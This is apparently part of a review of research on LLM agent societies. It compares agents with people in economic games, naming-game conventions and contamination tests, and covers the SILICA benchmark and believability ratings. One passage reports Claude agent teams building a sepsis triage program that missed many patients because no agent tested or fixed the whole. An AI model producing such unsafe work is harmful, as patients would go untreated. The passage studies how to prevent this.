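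The first human experiment used for comparison was a 2016 study of punishment by Jordan and colleagues. A player with $10 shares none of it, and an onlooker may pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. A newcomer then sends the onlooker some money, which the experimenter triples, and the onlooker decides how much to return. People sent more to onlookers who had punished, and those onlookers returned more.

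The basic agents punished every time, so there were no non-punishers to compare with the punishers. When the agents were given personas, some did not punish, but agents still sent about the same amount to onlookers who had punished as to those who had not. They sent more to punishers only after Cross and colleagues added a question about what kind of person the partner was.

| Share of money sent (standard deviation) | People | Agents with personas | Agents with personas and the partner question |
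|---|---|---|---|
| To punishers | 62% (37) | 48% (17) | 50% (13) |
| To non-punishers | 45% (38) | 48% (19) | 41% (16) |

The agents' difference of 9 points was smaller than the human difference of 16, but the agents varied much less than people did. Their effect was therefore larger when divided by the standard deviation, at about 0.6 compared with 0.4 for people. Cui and colleagues found the same inflation in experiments on single agents.

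The agents that punished also returned more money, as people who punished did, but the personas probably contributed to this pattern. Cross and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the 40 personas, and the prompt in this experiment included each persona's "cooperation tendency". An agent described as cooperative had a reason both to punish selfishness and to return money.

The second target was a 2014 experiment by Feinberg and colleagues. In each of six rounds, each player in a group of four received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among the group. Each player therefore got back only half of every point they contributed. In one version, players could send notes about someone to that person's next group. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone for a round.

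| Average contribution out of 60 (standard deviation) | People | Agents from the first study | Agents with a strategy question added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 17.5 (16.3) | 27.4 (12.4) | 12.5 (6.5) |
| With gossip | 29.8 (16.5) | 35.5 (10.2) | 30.4 (4.3) |
| With gossip and exclusion | 42.9 (14.8) | 36.7 (8.2) | 35.8 (6.6) |

The agents from the first study reproduced three of the six human patterns listed by Cross and colleagues. Adding a question about strategy raised this to five, while a question about emotions didn't help. But the strategy question included an instruction to maximise their own earnings selfishly, and it was partly about whether to become more or less cooperative as the rounds went on. Three of the six patterns were about how contributions changed over the rounds, so the question drew the agents' attention to some of the behaviour being tested. It also made their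 contributions even less varied.

The agents with the strategy question still reproduced the results of the punishment experiment, which is a better sign because Cross and colleagues had not added the question to explain those results. Removing components shows what these GPT-4o agents need to behave in a certain way, but it doesn't show that people need the same thing, since people in the original experiment took a partner's past behaviour into account without a special question.

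Cross and colleagues then used their agents to make two new predictions, which they have not tested on people. The share of agents that punished fell from 65% to 49% when they were told that nobody would find out, and a discussion before each round raised average contributions from 35.8 to 38.2. Earlier research had already made both directions plausible, so checking the size of the drop in punishment, 16 percentage points, would be more informative than checking either direction.

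### Matching a range instead of a group

Sreedhar and Chilton's *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* reports the most favourable figure. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $1 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People usually offer 40 to 50 cents and reject offers of 10 cents about 90% of the time, even though rejecting costs them money.

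Each simulation had five rounds, and the prompt described each player as "fair" or "greedy". With a separate GPT-4 agent for each player, 35 of 40 simulations (87.5%) were consistent with human behaviour, compared with 20 of 40 (50%) when a single GPT-4 wrote both players' parts. The gap was widest with two greedy players, where 80% of simulations with separate agents were consistent with human behaviour, compared with 10% for the single model. Hiding each player's personality from the other may have helped, and so may giving each agent only one strategy to plan.

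Sreedhar and Chilton used earlier studies to decide what fair and greedy players should do, and didn't compare the agents with people playing the same five rounds. In the first round, a fair proposer passed by offering 40 to 60 cents, and a greedy one by offering less than 50. Forty fair agents that all offered exactly 50 cents would therefore pass, although real people's offers vary. A greedy receiver failed by accepting an even split, which many greedy people might do.

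The 87.5% therefore measures how often agents stayed within a plausible range for their assigned personality, which is a weaker test than matching the average of a human group. GPT-4 could also give the rules from the game's name alone, so it may have reproduced human play from its training data. Sreedhar and Chilton think this is unlikely, because a single model drawing on that data should have done well too. But the single-model and multi-agent set-ups differed in other ways, so both could have drawn on the same data with different success.

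### Diffusion of responsibility without a human team

Researchers also use ideas from human psychology to explain what groups of agents do. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané published experiments on why people may fail to help in an emergency when others are present. One explanation, which they called diffusion of responsibility, is that each person feels less responsible because someone else could act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) use the term when a team of Claude agents fails to prevent a harm that a single agent would have prevented.

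In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, at $4,000 each, would alone bring the average to $1,080. A single agent had to make this trade-off itself, while in the team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder.

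The programs written by teams often caught fewer cases than those written by a single agent. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 lower with Sonnet 4.6. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents.

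Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Over all five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 0.039, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. For a program that recommended news articles, they accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so the estimates don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

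The psychological term did lead to a useful remedy. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program greatly reduced the gap on the sepsis task for most models, and worked more reliably when combined with a written safety specification. Telling *every* coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, as one would expect if each coder takes less responsibility when everyone shares it.

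But the coders may simply have been following their instructions. Each was assigned one part of the program, and developers train models to follow instructions closely. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. A bystander in an emergency usually has no such assignment. The single agents and the teams differed in both the number of agents and what each was assigned to do, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered.

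Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to make agent teams safer, not to simulate people, and they define diffusion of responsibility by what the agents do. The term is useful for that purpose, but applying it to agents doesn't show that they share a human process, just as calling an agent's database "episodic memory" doesn't. To test for a rule match, researchers could give people the same sepsis task, with some working alone and others in teams with the same division of labour. They could then make every team member, human or agent, responsible for the whole program and vary only the number of teammates. If people and agents both became less likely to fix a problem as the team grew, and by similar amounts, the term would describe something they share.

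## Remembered results or responses to the situation

Darley and Latané's bystander experiments are in most psychology textbooks, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ultimatum game are at least as famous. A language model's training data almost certainly includes descriptions of all three. So when agents reproduce a well-known result, they may be responding to the situation, or the model may be repeating the result from its training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" for this problem, in which the training data contains the experiment or its findings.

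Gao and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by choosing the little-known 11–20 game. What contamination would do is harder to tell with groups, because no single agent decides the result. The longest argument about this concerns a game where a group must agree on a name.

### Agreeing on a name

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical rules of the naming game. Each agent starts with an empty list of names for an object. In each step, a random speaker says a name from its list to a random listener, inventing one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

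Suppose that Ines, Eva, Tom and Sam need a name for a new kind of bun:

| Step | What happens | Ines | Eva | Tom | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines invents "knot" and says it to Eva | knot | knot | – | – |
| 2 | Tom invents "twist" and says it to Sam | knot | knot | twist | twist |
| 3 | Eva says "knot" to Tom | knot | knot | twist, knot | twist |
| 4 | Ines says "knot" to Tom, who has it | knot | knot | knot | twist |
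| 5 | Tom says "knot" to Sam | knot | knot | knot | twist, knot |
| 6 | Eva says "knot" to Sam, who has it | knot | knot | knot | knot |

Nobody proposed a common name to the whole group, and the group could have settled on "twist" if Tom had spoken to Eva in step 3. Groups of people also settle on a shared name in laboratory versions of the game.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a variant. In each interaction, two of 24 agents simultaneously picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained the agent's last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

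All four models formed conventions. Nearly all pairs matched within about 15 population rounds, except with Llama 2, which took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The second finding was that groups favoured particular names even when single agents did not. Choosing between the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not reliably different from half. Yet all 40 groups of such agents settled on M. The preference appeared only once agents had a history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

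Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, later found that interaction can strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. The direction depends on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between the names "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Large enough groups running on a given model always settled on the same name.

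The third finding concerns committed minorities, agents that always use a new name whatever the others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a group that had agreed on one of two names and counted how many committed agents it took to make everyone switch.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the favoured name | Needed to overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
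| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Only Claude came close to that with both names. The agents show the same general phenomenon as people, but most of their thresholds differ from the human one.

### Two objections and a reply

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that the simulation's code includes the rule that agents delete their other names after a match. This makes another match on the same name more likely, so they consider it trivial that agents keep using that name.

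Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is part of the standard game. They also pointed out that it explains only how a pair comes to agree. Different pairs agree on different names at first, and if every pair stuck to its own name, the group would never agree.

The model also seems to have chosen the names itself. Llama 3.1 agents repeated the successful name after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. If code had forced the repetition, the first figure would be 100%.

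Agreement is still weak evidence about how the agents choose, because many rules lead to it. De Nobili and colleagues ran the classical game with three small open models, which answered yes or no in place of the usual check of the listener's list. Mistral 7B mostly gave the answer the check would have given. Llama 3.1 8B, at the highest temperature, at first accepted about half of the names that were not on its list. Phi-3 14B rejected between 25% and 70% of the names that were on its list, depending on the temperature. Groups of each model generally reached agreement, although Phi-3 at the lowest temperature had not done so when the simulation ended.

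Phi-3 may not have been making mistakes. The prompt listed the agent's words and asked "Do we add w to the list?", with the proposed name in place of w. If the name was already on the list, "no" was a sensible answer.

Barrie and Törnberg's second objection is contamination, meaning that the agents might have been reproducing descriptions of such games from their training data. They showed 14 models the rules that Flint Ashery and colleagues had used and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted that the players would settle on one option. Agents reproducing this material would look the same as agents whose interactions had produced a convention.

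In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. So the models' prediction that the game would settle down was about two players who meet repeatedly, and it does not explain how 24 agents with changing partners agree.

Suppose there are two names, Q and M, and every agent strictly follows the textbook strategy, repeating its name after a match and copying its partner's after a mismatch. Matched pairs keep their names and mismatched pairs swap them, so a group that starts with six Qs and four Ms will always have that split. The strategy alone would not produce agreement, so the agents' longer histories or their uneven treatment of the two names must have contributed.

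Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a minority could not overturn the outcome if the model were reproducing a remembered ending. Their argument rules out a fixed ending, but the model could still be following a remembered strategy. Under the same strict rule, even one committed agent would eventually convert everybody, because ordinary agents copy it after each mismatch and it never copies them.

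The collective bias is probably Flint Ashery and colleagues' best evidence against recall. The literature on coordination games gives no reason for M to beat Q, or for one model to prefer "her" and another "his". *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) adds that groups of 24 GPT-4o agents agreed on one of three names even when the prompt offered no rewards, so the agents did not need a description of payoffs to reach agreement. But Flint Ashery and colleagues think the bias may be specific to language models, so although it suggests that the agents respond to their histories, it does not suggest that they respond as people would.

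Researchers could test directly whether people and agents follow the same rules. With two names, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five interactions has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured what Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents do in each state. Researchers could put people in a sample of the same states and compare their choices with the agents' choices.

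### Recognising an experiment and using what one knows

Models recognise many experiments besides the naming game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) reviews 576 simulations and describes a test in which six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the simulations' instructions and correctly identified the aim in 65% of cases. The rate was about 95% for bargaining games, 63% for coordination games and 8% for simulations of crowd movement. Older models identified the aim in 51% of cases in a pilot study, but it covered only 39 papers, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

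Agents may behave differently when they recognise the theory being tested. In one simulation that the same paper reran, agents had to decide who their friends and enemies were. Fritz Heider's balance theory predicts stable patterns, such as being friends with the enemy of one's enemy. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, 61% of the groups of three ended up balanced, and some agents named Heider's theory in their written reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34%. However, the second version also gave agents less information, so some may have misjudged who was friends with whom.

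People can also recognise what an experiment is about, and this can affect their responses. In 1959, Martin Orne reported an effect that appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students reached the equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people. However, the participants in most experiments have not read most of the social science literature.

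A model that can state a result may not reproduce it in a simulation. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 classic social experiments, both by asking for the direction of each effect and by running groups of agents to see whether the effect appeared. On a score that rewards correct directions, the best results were 0.847 for stating the effect and 0.453 for producing it. Barrie and Törnberg's questions, which test what a model can state, don't establish whether it uses that information during the game.

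Contamination also affects matches and mismatches differently. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) argues that if models have already read how people reacted to an experiment's material, their answers should be more human, which would make a mismatch more convincing evidence of a difference. This seems right when the training data describe how people behaved. But a model that has read the mathematical solution to a game might play it more rationally than people do, and contamination would then cause the mismatch.

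Ruling out contamination completely is difficult. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers would have to train their own model, use one whose training data are public, or study only events later than the model's training data. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game, but it would need to be worth studying, and somebody would have to find out how people play it. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, adds that researchers should search the major public datasets for the new game before testing any model, so that they cannot later blame contamination for any unexpected result.

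Another method, the altered-payoff test, takes fewer resources. Researchers keep a famous game but change the rewards so that the well-known behaviour no longer benefits the player. An agent that still behaves that way is probably relying on memory or habit.

### Five games and twelve models

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, combined this test with several others in a benchmark called SILICA. It covers five kinds of game:

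- a Prisoner's Dilemma with two agents and ten rounds
- a public-goods game, in which four agents receive 20 points in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put in a common pot
- bargaining games, mainly the ultimatum game
- the 11–20 game
- the naming game, with 24 agents, ten names and committed minorities

Twelve open models played them, in 9,115 runs in total. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families and had at most 32 billion parameters.

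For most of the human results, Bin Tareaf used an equivalence test. It checks whether two results differ by less than a margin fixed in advance, rather than whether they differ at all, as an ordinary significance test does. For example, people contribute about 50% of their points in the first round of a public-goods game, and Bin Tareaf set the margin for this result at 10 percentage points either way. The agents pass only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them and people lies between −10 and +10.

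Llama 3.1 8B contributed 55% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points over 30 runs. The difference from people is 5 points, and its standard error is 10 / √30, or about 1.8. For 30 runs, a 90% interval extends 1.7 standard errors either way:

5 ± 1.7 × 1.8 = 1.9 to 8.1

The whole interval lies within the margin, so the model passes. An ordinary test would have found a significant difference, because the interval does not include zero, but the difference is too small to matter by the standard chosen beforehand.

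If there had been only three runs with the same average and spread, the interval would run from about −12 to +22. An ordinary test would show no significant difference, and a careless researcher might report that agents and people behave alike. The equivalence test would not support that conclusion because a difference of 20 points would still be plausible, so a model can't pass it just because there are too few data.

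The test treats the human figure as exact. It also checks only the average, so Qwen3-14B passed even though its standard deviation rounded to 0.00.

| Measure | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share contributed in round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods: share contributed in round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: rate of cooperation | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game: share offered | 40% | 1 of 12 |
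| Dictator game: share given away | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Naming game: a convention forms | Always | 10 of 12 |

(For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model only had to fall within the range. For the naming game, it had to form a convention in most runs.)

The first two rows are the most informative. Agents often started the public-goods game like people but then diverged from them. People's contributions decline over the rounds, largely because many of them are conditional cooperators. Of the 11 models, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. Bin Tareaf ran a short hand-written rule for conditional cooperation in the same game, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, following the human pattern better than nearly all the language models did.

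A remembered answer might explain this contrast. A model could recall that people give about half and apply that in the first round, whereas a decline requires the agents to respond to one another. But half is also an obvious compromise to someone who has never heard of the game, so the match in round 1 does not prove recall.

The results differed even more from the human ones when agents could pay to punish others by taking points away from them. This option raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by up to 53 percentage points. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment.

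In the 11–20 game, larger Qwen3 models made choices closer to people's. Bin Tareaf measured how far, on average, the agents' choices would have to move to reproduce the human distribution. The distance was 5.7 shekels for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.6 shekels for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the larger model was not close to people in the public-goods game, where it contributed nothing in the last round, or in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it cooperated in 95% of rounds.

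### Changes of form and changes of content

In a perturbation test, researchers change one feature of the set-up and run the simulation again. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of change. Some alter only how information is presented to an agent, such as rewriting a persona paragraph as a list. Others alter the content or design, such as the agent's goals or the size of the group.

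A good stand-in for people may well react to a change in content. If Ines's persona describes her as selfish, she should probably share less. A large reaction to the layout of her persona is much harder to justify.

In SILICA, changes of content had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes of form in 8 of 71. So the models were mostly sensitive to things that could reasonably matter. But some of the eight effects of form were very large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds, but cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order. The same swap lowered Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation by 40 points. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when its persona was written as a sentence, and in none when it was written as a table.

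The line between form and content is sometimes debatable. Bin Tareaf counts an instruction to reason step by step as a change of design, although it adds nothing about the game or the players. The instruction reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, so a researcher who added it only to get better answers could make a cooperative society hostile.

Larger models can also be sensitive to layout. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same strategic persona in different layouts, and changing only the layout shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted cooperation by only 1 point in another company's model. Researchers therefore have to measure sensitivity for each model, and a result found with one layout may not hold with another.

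People are sensitive to wording and order too. Survey researchers routinely vary the order of answers because it affects what people choose, and the name of a game can change how people play it. An agent can therefore react somewhat to form and still be human-like. However, SILICA has human data only for the standard versions of its games, so finding out whether a fall of 58 points is inhuman would require swapping the order of the actions for people as well. A shift that large in people would be surprising, but testing for it would be more reliable than intuition.

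### When the remembered answer stops paying

The ultimatum game gives the clearest example of an altered-payoff test. In SILICA, the first agent offers the second a share of 100 points. Normally, both get nothing if the second agent rejects the offer, yet people tend to reject offers below about a third of the points.

In the altered version, the second agent receives 40 points for rejecting. It should now reject anything below 40. Memory and payoffs give different advice only for a narrow range of offers:

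| Offer | Remembered human habit | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Reject | Reject |
| 37 | Accept | Reject |
| 45 | Accept | Accept |

An offer of 37 is a good test even without new human data, because a person who cared only about money would reject it to get 40, and a person offended by an unequal split would reject it too.

At first, the test hardly worked because the same model played both roles, and most models never made an offer in the range where the two predictions differ. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 and recorded which ones each model rejected. A model's threshold is the point at which it switches from rejecting offers to accepting them.

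| What happened to the threshold when rejecting paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| It was where the payoffs put it | 1 |
| It moved in the right direction | 2 |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| It appeared for the first time, near the human value | 1 |
| The model had no clear threshold | 3 |

The successful model was R1-Distill, which has 7 billion parameters and was the only one of the twelve trained specifically to reason. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more.

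Qwen3-32B looks most like recall. It had no threshold in the normal game. In the altered game, it lost points by rejecting offers up to 30 and accepting 33 and 37, roughly as people do in the normal game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40, which doesn't look like memory of human behaviour or a response to the payoffs.

The fixed schedule was needed because the average rejection rate would have hidden these differences. A model that rejects every offer correctly rejects all the low ones in the altered game, so its average can look like a sensible response to the new rewards.

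Models also showed signs of relying on memory in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Textbooks explain that players have a reason to defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models tested showed some defection of this kind.

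An agent can pass an altered-payoff test and still behave unlike people. R1-Distill responded correctly to the new rewards in the ultimatum game, but it cooperated in 73% of rounds of the normal Prisoner's Dilemma, well above the human range. The test can show that an agent does not depend on a remembered result, but to learn whether it weighs the rewards as a person would, researchers need people to play the altered game too.

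Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the games. The models' answers did not predict their behaviour, which weakens the inference that Barrie and Törnberg drew from similar questions. A model can respond to a game's payoffs or follow a familiar pattern whether or not it can name the game.

### What shuffling the names revealed

SILICA's naming game at first seemed to support Barrie and Törnberg. Six models had formed a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept records of the early interactions for five of them, and in each, all of the first 20 interactions were matches. The agents had had no time to negotiate, so they seemed to have had the answer before the game began.

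But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and all of them had picked the first. The program also used the first name whenever it could not read a reply. The twenty-four agents could therefore have agreed at once without any knowledge of coordination games.

Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent. The five models still formed conventions and settled on the same names as before, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. So their instant agreement had come partly from the order of the list and partly from a preference for particular names. Qwen2.5-7B depended more on the order. It reached agreement in only two of three shuffled runs and took at least 14 times as long.

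The original study does not have this flaw, because Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for every player in every interaction. They also left A out of their main list of ten letters. When they offered the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents strongly preferred A from the start, and their groups always settled on it.

The shuffled runs therefore support both explanations. Some agreement does come from exchanging names, as Flint Ashery and colleagues maintain, but agents that are copies of one model also share preferences before they meet, and these can produce much of the agreement. The models that formed conventions did so between 2 and 28 times faster than the classical naming game, in which agents start without any shared preference. Shared preferences differ from contamination because agents can have them without remembering any experiment. They also make the result different from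 a convention formed by people who start with different preferences.

The models resembled people less in how they responded to committed minorities than in forming conventions at all. In SILICA, the human threshold is between 21% and 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models. Two switched with a minority of 20%, while the other five needed at least 30% and so were clearly more resistant than people. With 24 agents, the gap between 20% and 21% is less than one agent, so the first two may be closer to people than the formal result suggests.

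### How strong a claim the results allow

Bin Tareaf sorts claims into three tiers. A Tier 1 claim is exploratory and only has to hold for one model in the standard set-up. A Tier 2 claim is robust, which means it must hold under most of the perturbations in at least three families of models, and the altered payoffs must not reverse it. A Tier 3 claim is transferable to people. For this tier, the agents must also pass an equivalence test, and their transcripts must fit the mechanism found in human experiments.

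No result reached Tier 3. The formation of conventions reached Tier 2, and everything else stayed in Tier 1.

The Tier 2 verdict is open to question. In the altered naming game, agents earned points for choosing *different* names. Bin Tareaf treats the finding as better supported because this change did not reverse it. But an agent that responded to the rewards would stop matching its partner. If conventions persist when they lose agents points, that is a sign of habit, a shared preference or recall, and should weaken the finding. The criterion better suits a claim such as "agents follow their incentives", which the altered payoffs are designed to challenge.

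Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the analysis plan and the margins about three hours before the first recorded run, which makes it harder to adjust the standards to the results. Bin Tareaf added the tiers, the shuffled lists and the fixed schedule of offers later, although the lists and the schedule made the conclusions more cautious or more precise.

SILICA has one author, and no independent analyst checked it. Bin Tareaf found the problem with the name list by reading transcripts, and also found two incorrectly copied values in the human data for the 11–20 game. Similar errors may remain, but the code, transcripts and results are public. The human data are also limited because most participants were university students in Europe, North America and Israel, and offers in the ultimatum game vary between cultures.

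The most important limit is the choice of models. All twelve could run on a single consumer graphics card, and the only reasoning model completed just part of the tests. But it was the one that set its threshold correctly in the altered ultimatum game, so stronger reasoning models might do much better on the altered payoffs. They might also recognise more of the experiments.

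## What observers' impressions of human-likeness are worth

Tests like those in SILICA need thousands of runs and human data for comparison. Reading what the agents wrote and judging whether it sounds human is much quicker. Researchers have relied heavily on such judgements, but people attributed minds to text long before language models existed.

### Why fluent text suggests a mind

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around that word and put the pieces into a template. Given "I am worried about my job", it could reply "How long have you been worried about your job?", although nothing in the program represented jobs or worry. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to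 leave the room while she talked to it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) treats ELIZA as an early example of people reacting strongly to text produced by a simple method.

*LLMorphism* (2026) offers an explanation. For most of history, only people could hold an open-ended conversation, so it made sense to assume a mind behind fluent, responsive language. Descartes argued that no machine could use words appropriately in every situation, as people can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting mistake "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds, and warns that people may make it even when they know the speaker is a computer, as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

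Recent experiments have identified some of what makes a chatbot seem human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots in more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. Chatbots seemed more human when they were warm and when they showed an understanding of the user's feelings, especially on personal topics such as relationships. Competence increased trust in the chatbots but did not make them seem more human. In other work, text that reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions made a system seem more conscious. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presentation alone also affected people's impressions.

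These triggers have little to do with how an agent handles information. If a modeller told Ines to be affectionate, readers would probably find her more human, but her program would still leave Tom's mistake about the school out of the prompt. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* therefore proposes varying the triggers separately from how the system works. If people's judgements change only with the triggers, they are evidence about the observers rather than the system.

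Familiarity with language models doesn't seem to stop people from seeing minds in them. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most American participants gave language models at least some chance of being conscious. Participants who used ChatGPT more often also gave it a higher chance, though people inclined to see a mind in it may use it more.

Even a judge who is trying to spot the machine can be misled. In a three-party Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Taillandier and colleagues cite results in which judges picked the machine as the person 56% of the time when it was Llama 3.1 and 73% of the time when it was GPT-4.5. Judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have picked it about 50% of the time, so they must have been picking up a real difference, which they took as a sign of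 being human.

### How raters judged Generative Agents

Something similar happened in the evaluation of Generative Agents. One hundred raters each watched a replay of one agent's life in Smallville and could read its entire memory stream. They then ranked five answers to each of five interview questions, such as what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. One answer came from the full program, three from versions with some or all of the memory switched off, and one from an online worker who had watched the same replay and answered in character.

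Park and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players. Two sources with equal scores should each win about half of the contests between them.

| Source of the answer | Score | Estimated chance of beating the human-written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 | 88% |
| Without reflections | 26.88 | 74% |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 | 67% |
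| Online worker | 22.95 | – |
| Without any stored memories | 21.21 | 39% |

(The last column assumes TrueSkill's standard settings, which seems likely because the scores average about 25.)

Each kind of memory made the answers more believable. Park and colleagues reported a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom scores. That figure exaggerates the gap because they divided it by the uncertainty in the scores, which shrinks as more raters take part, instead of by how much the raters disagreed.

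More surprisingly, the full program beat the human writers, which should not happen if the raters were measuring closeness to human behaviour. But the writers were strangers improvising as cartoon characters, and Park and colleagues meant them only as a check on the program's basic competence. A writer might also forget a detail that the program could retrieve word for word.

The ranking therefore measures how well an answer reads and how well it fits a character's record. That is useful for a video game, but it does not show what a real person would do. Ines might warn Eva at once or keep quiet until she hears more. Both are believable, so a researcher would have to observe real bakers to learn which is more common.

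### How often researchers rely on believability

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 simulations in which LLM agents interacted and were meant to reproduce human social behaviour. They recorded how each team had checked its results:

| Method | Main check | Supporting check |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
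| Loose comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with human data | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with other simulations | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

(Some studies had more than one main check.)

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their main method. Subjective assessment here includes raters scoring believability and researchers recognising a familiar pattern, such as an echo chamber. In some studies, the rater was a language model. One team compared its agents with Generative Agents and concluded that they were not obviously less believable, so its evidence was only as reliable as the original raters' impressions.

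Roughly half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based models. These comparisons often revealed differences that readers had missed, such as language models writing longer, politer and more articulate messages than people.

Most of the studies also reported a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a run with 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps, needs 100,000 model calls, which cost about $5 with a very cheap model in June 2025. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of each combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs about $5,000. One person classified all the studies. The search ended in March 2025, so the proportions may have changed since.

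### From convincing agents to a convincing town

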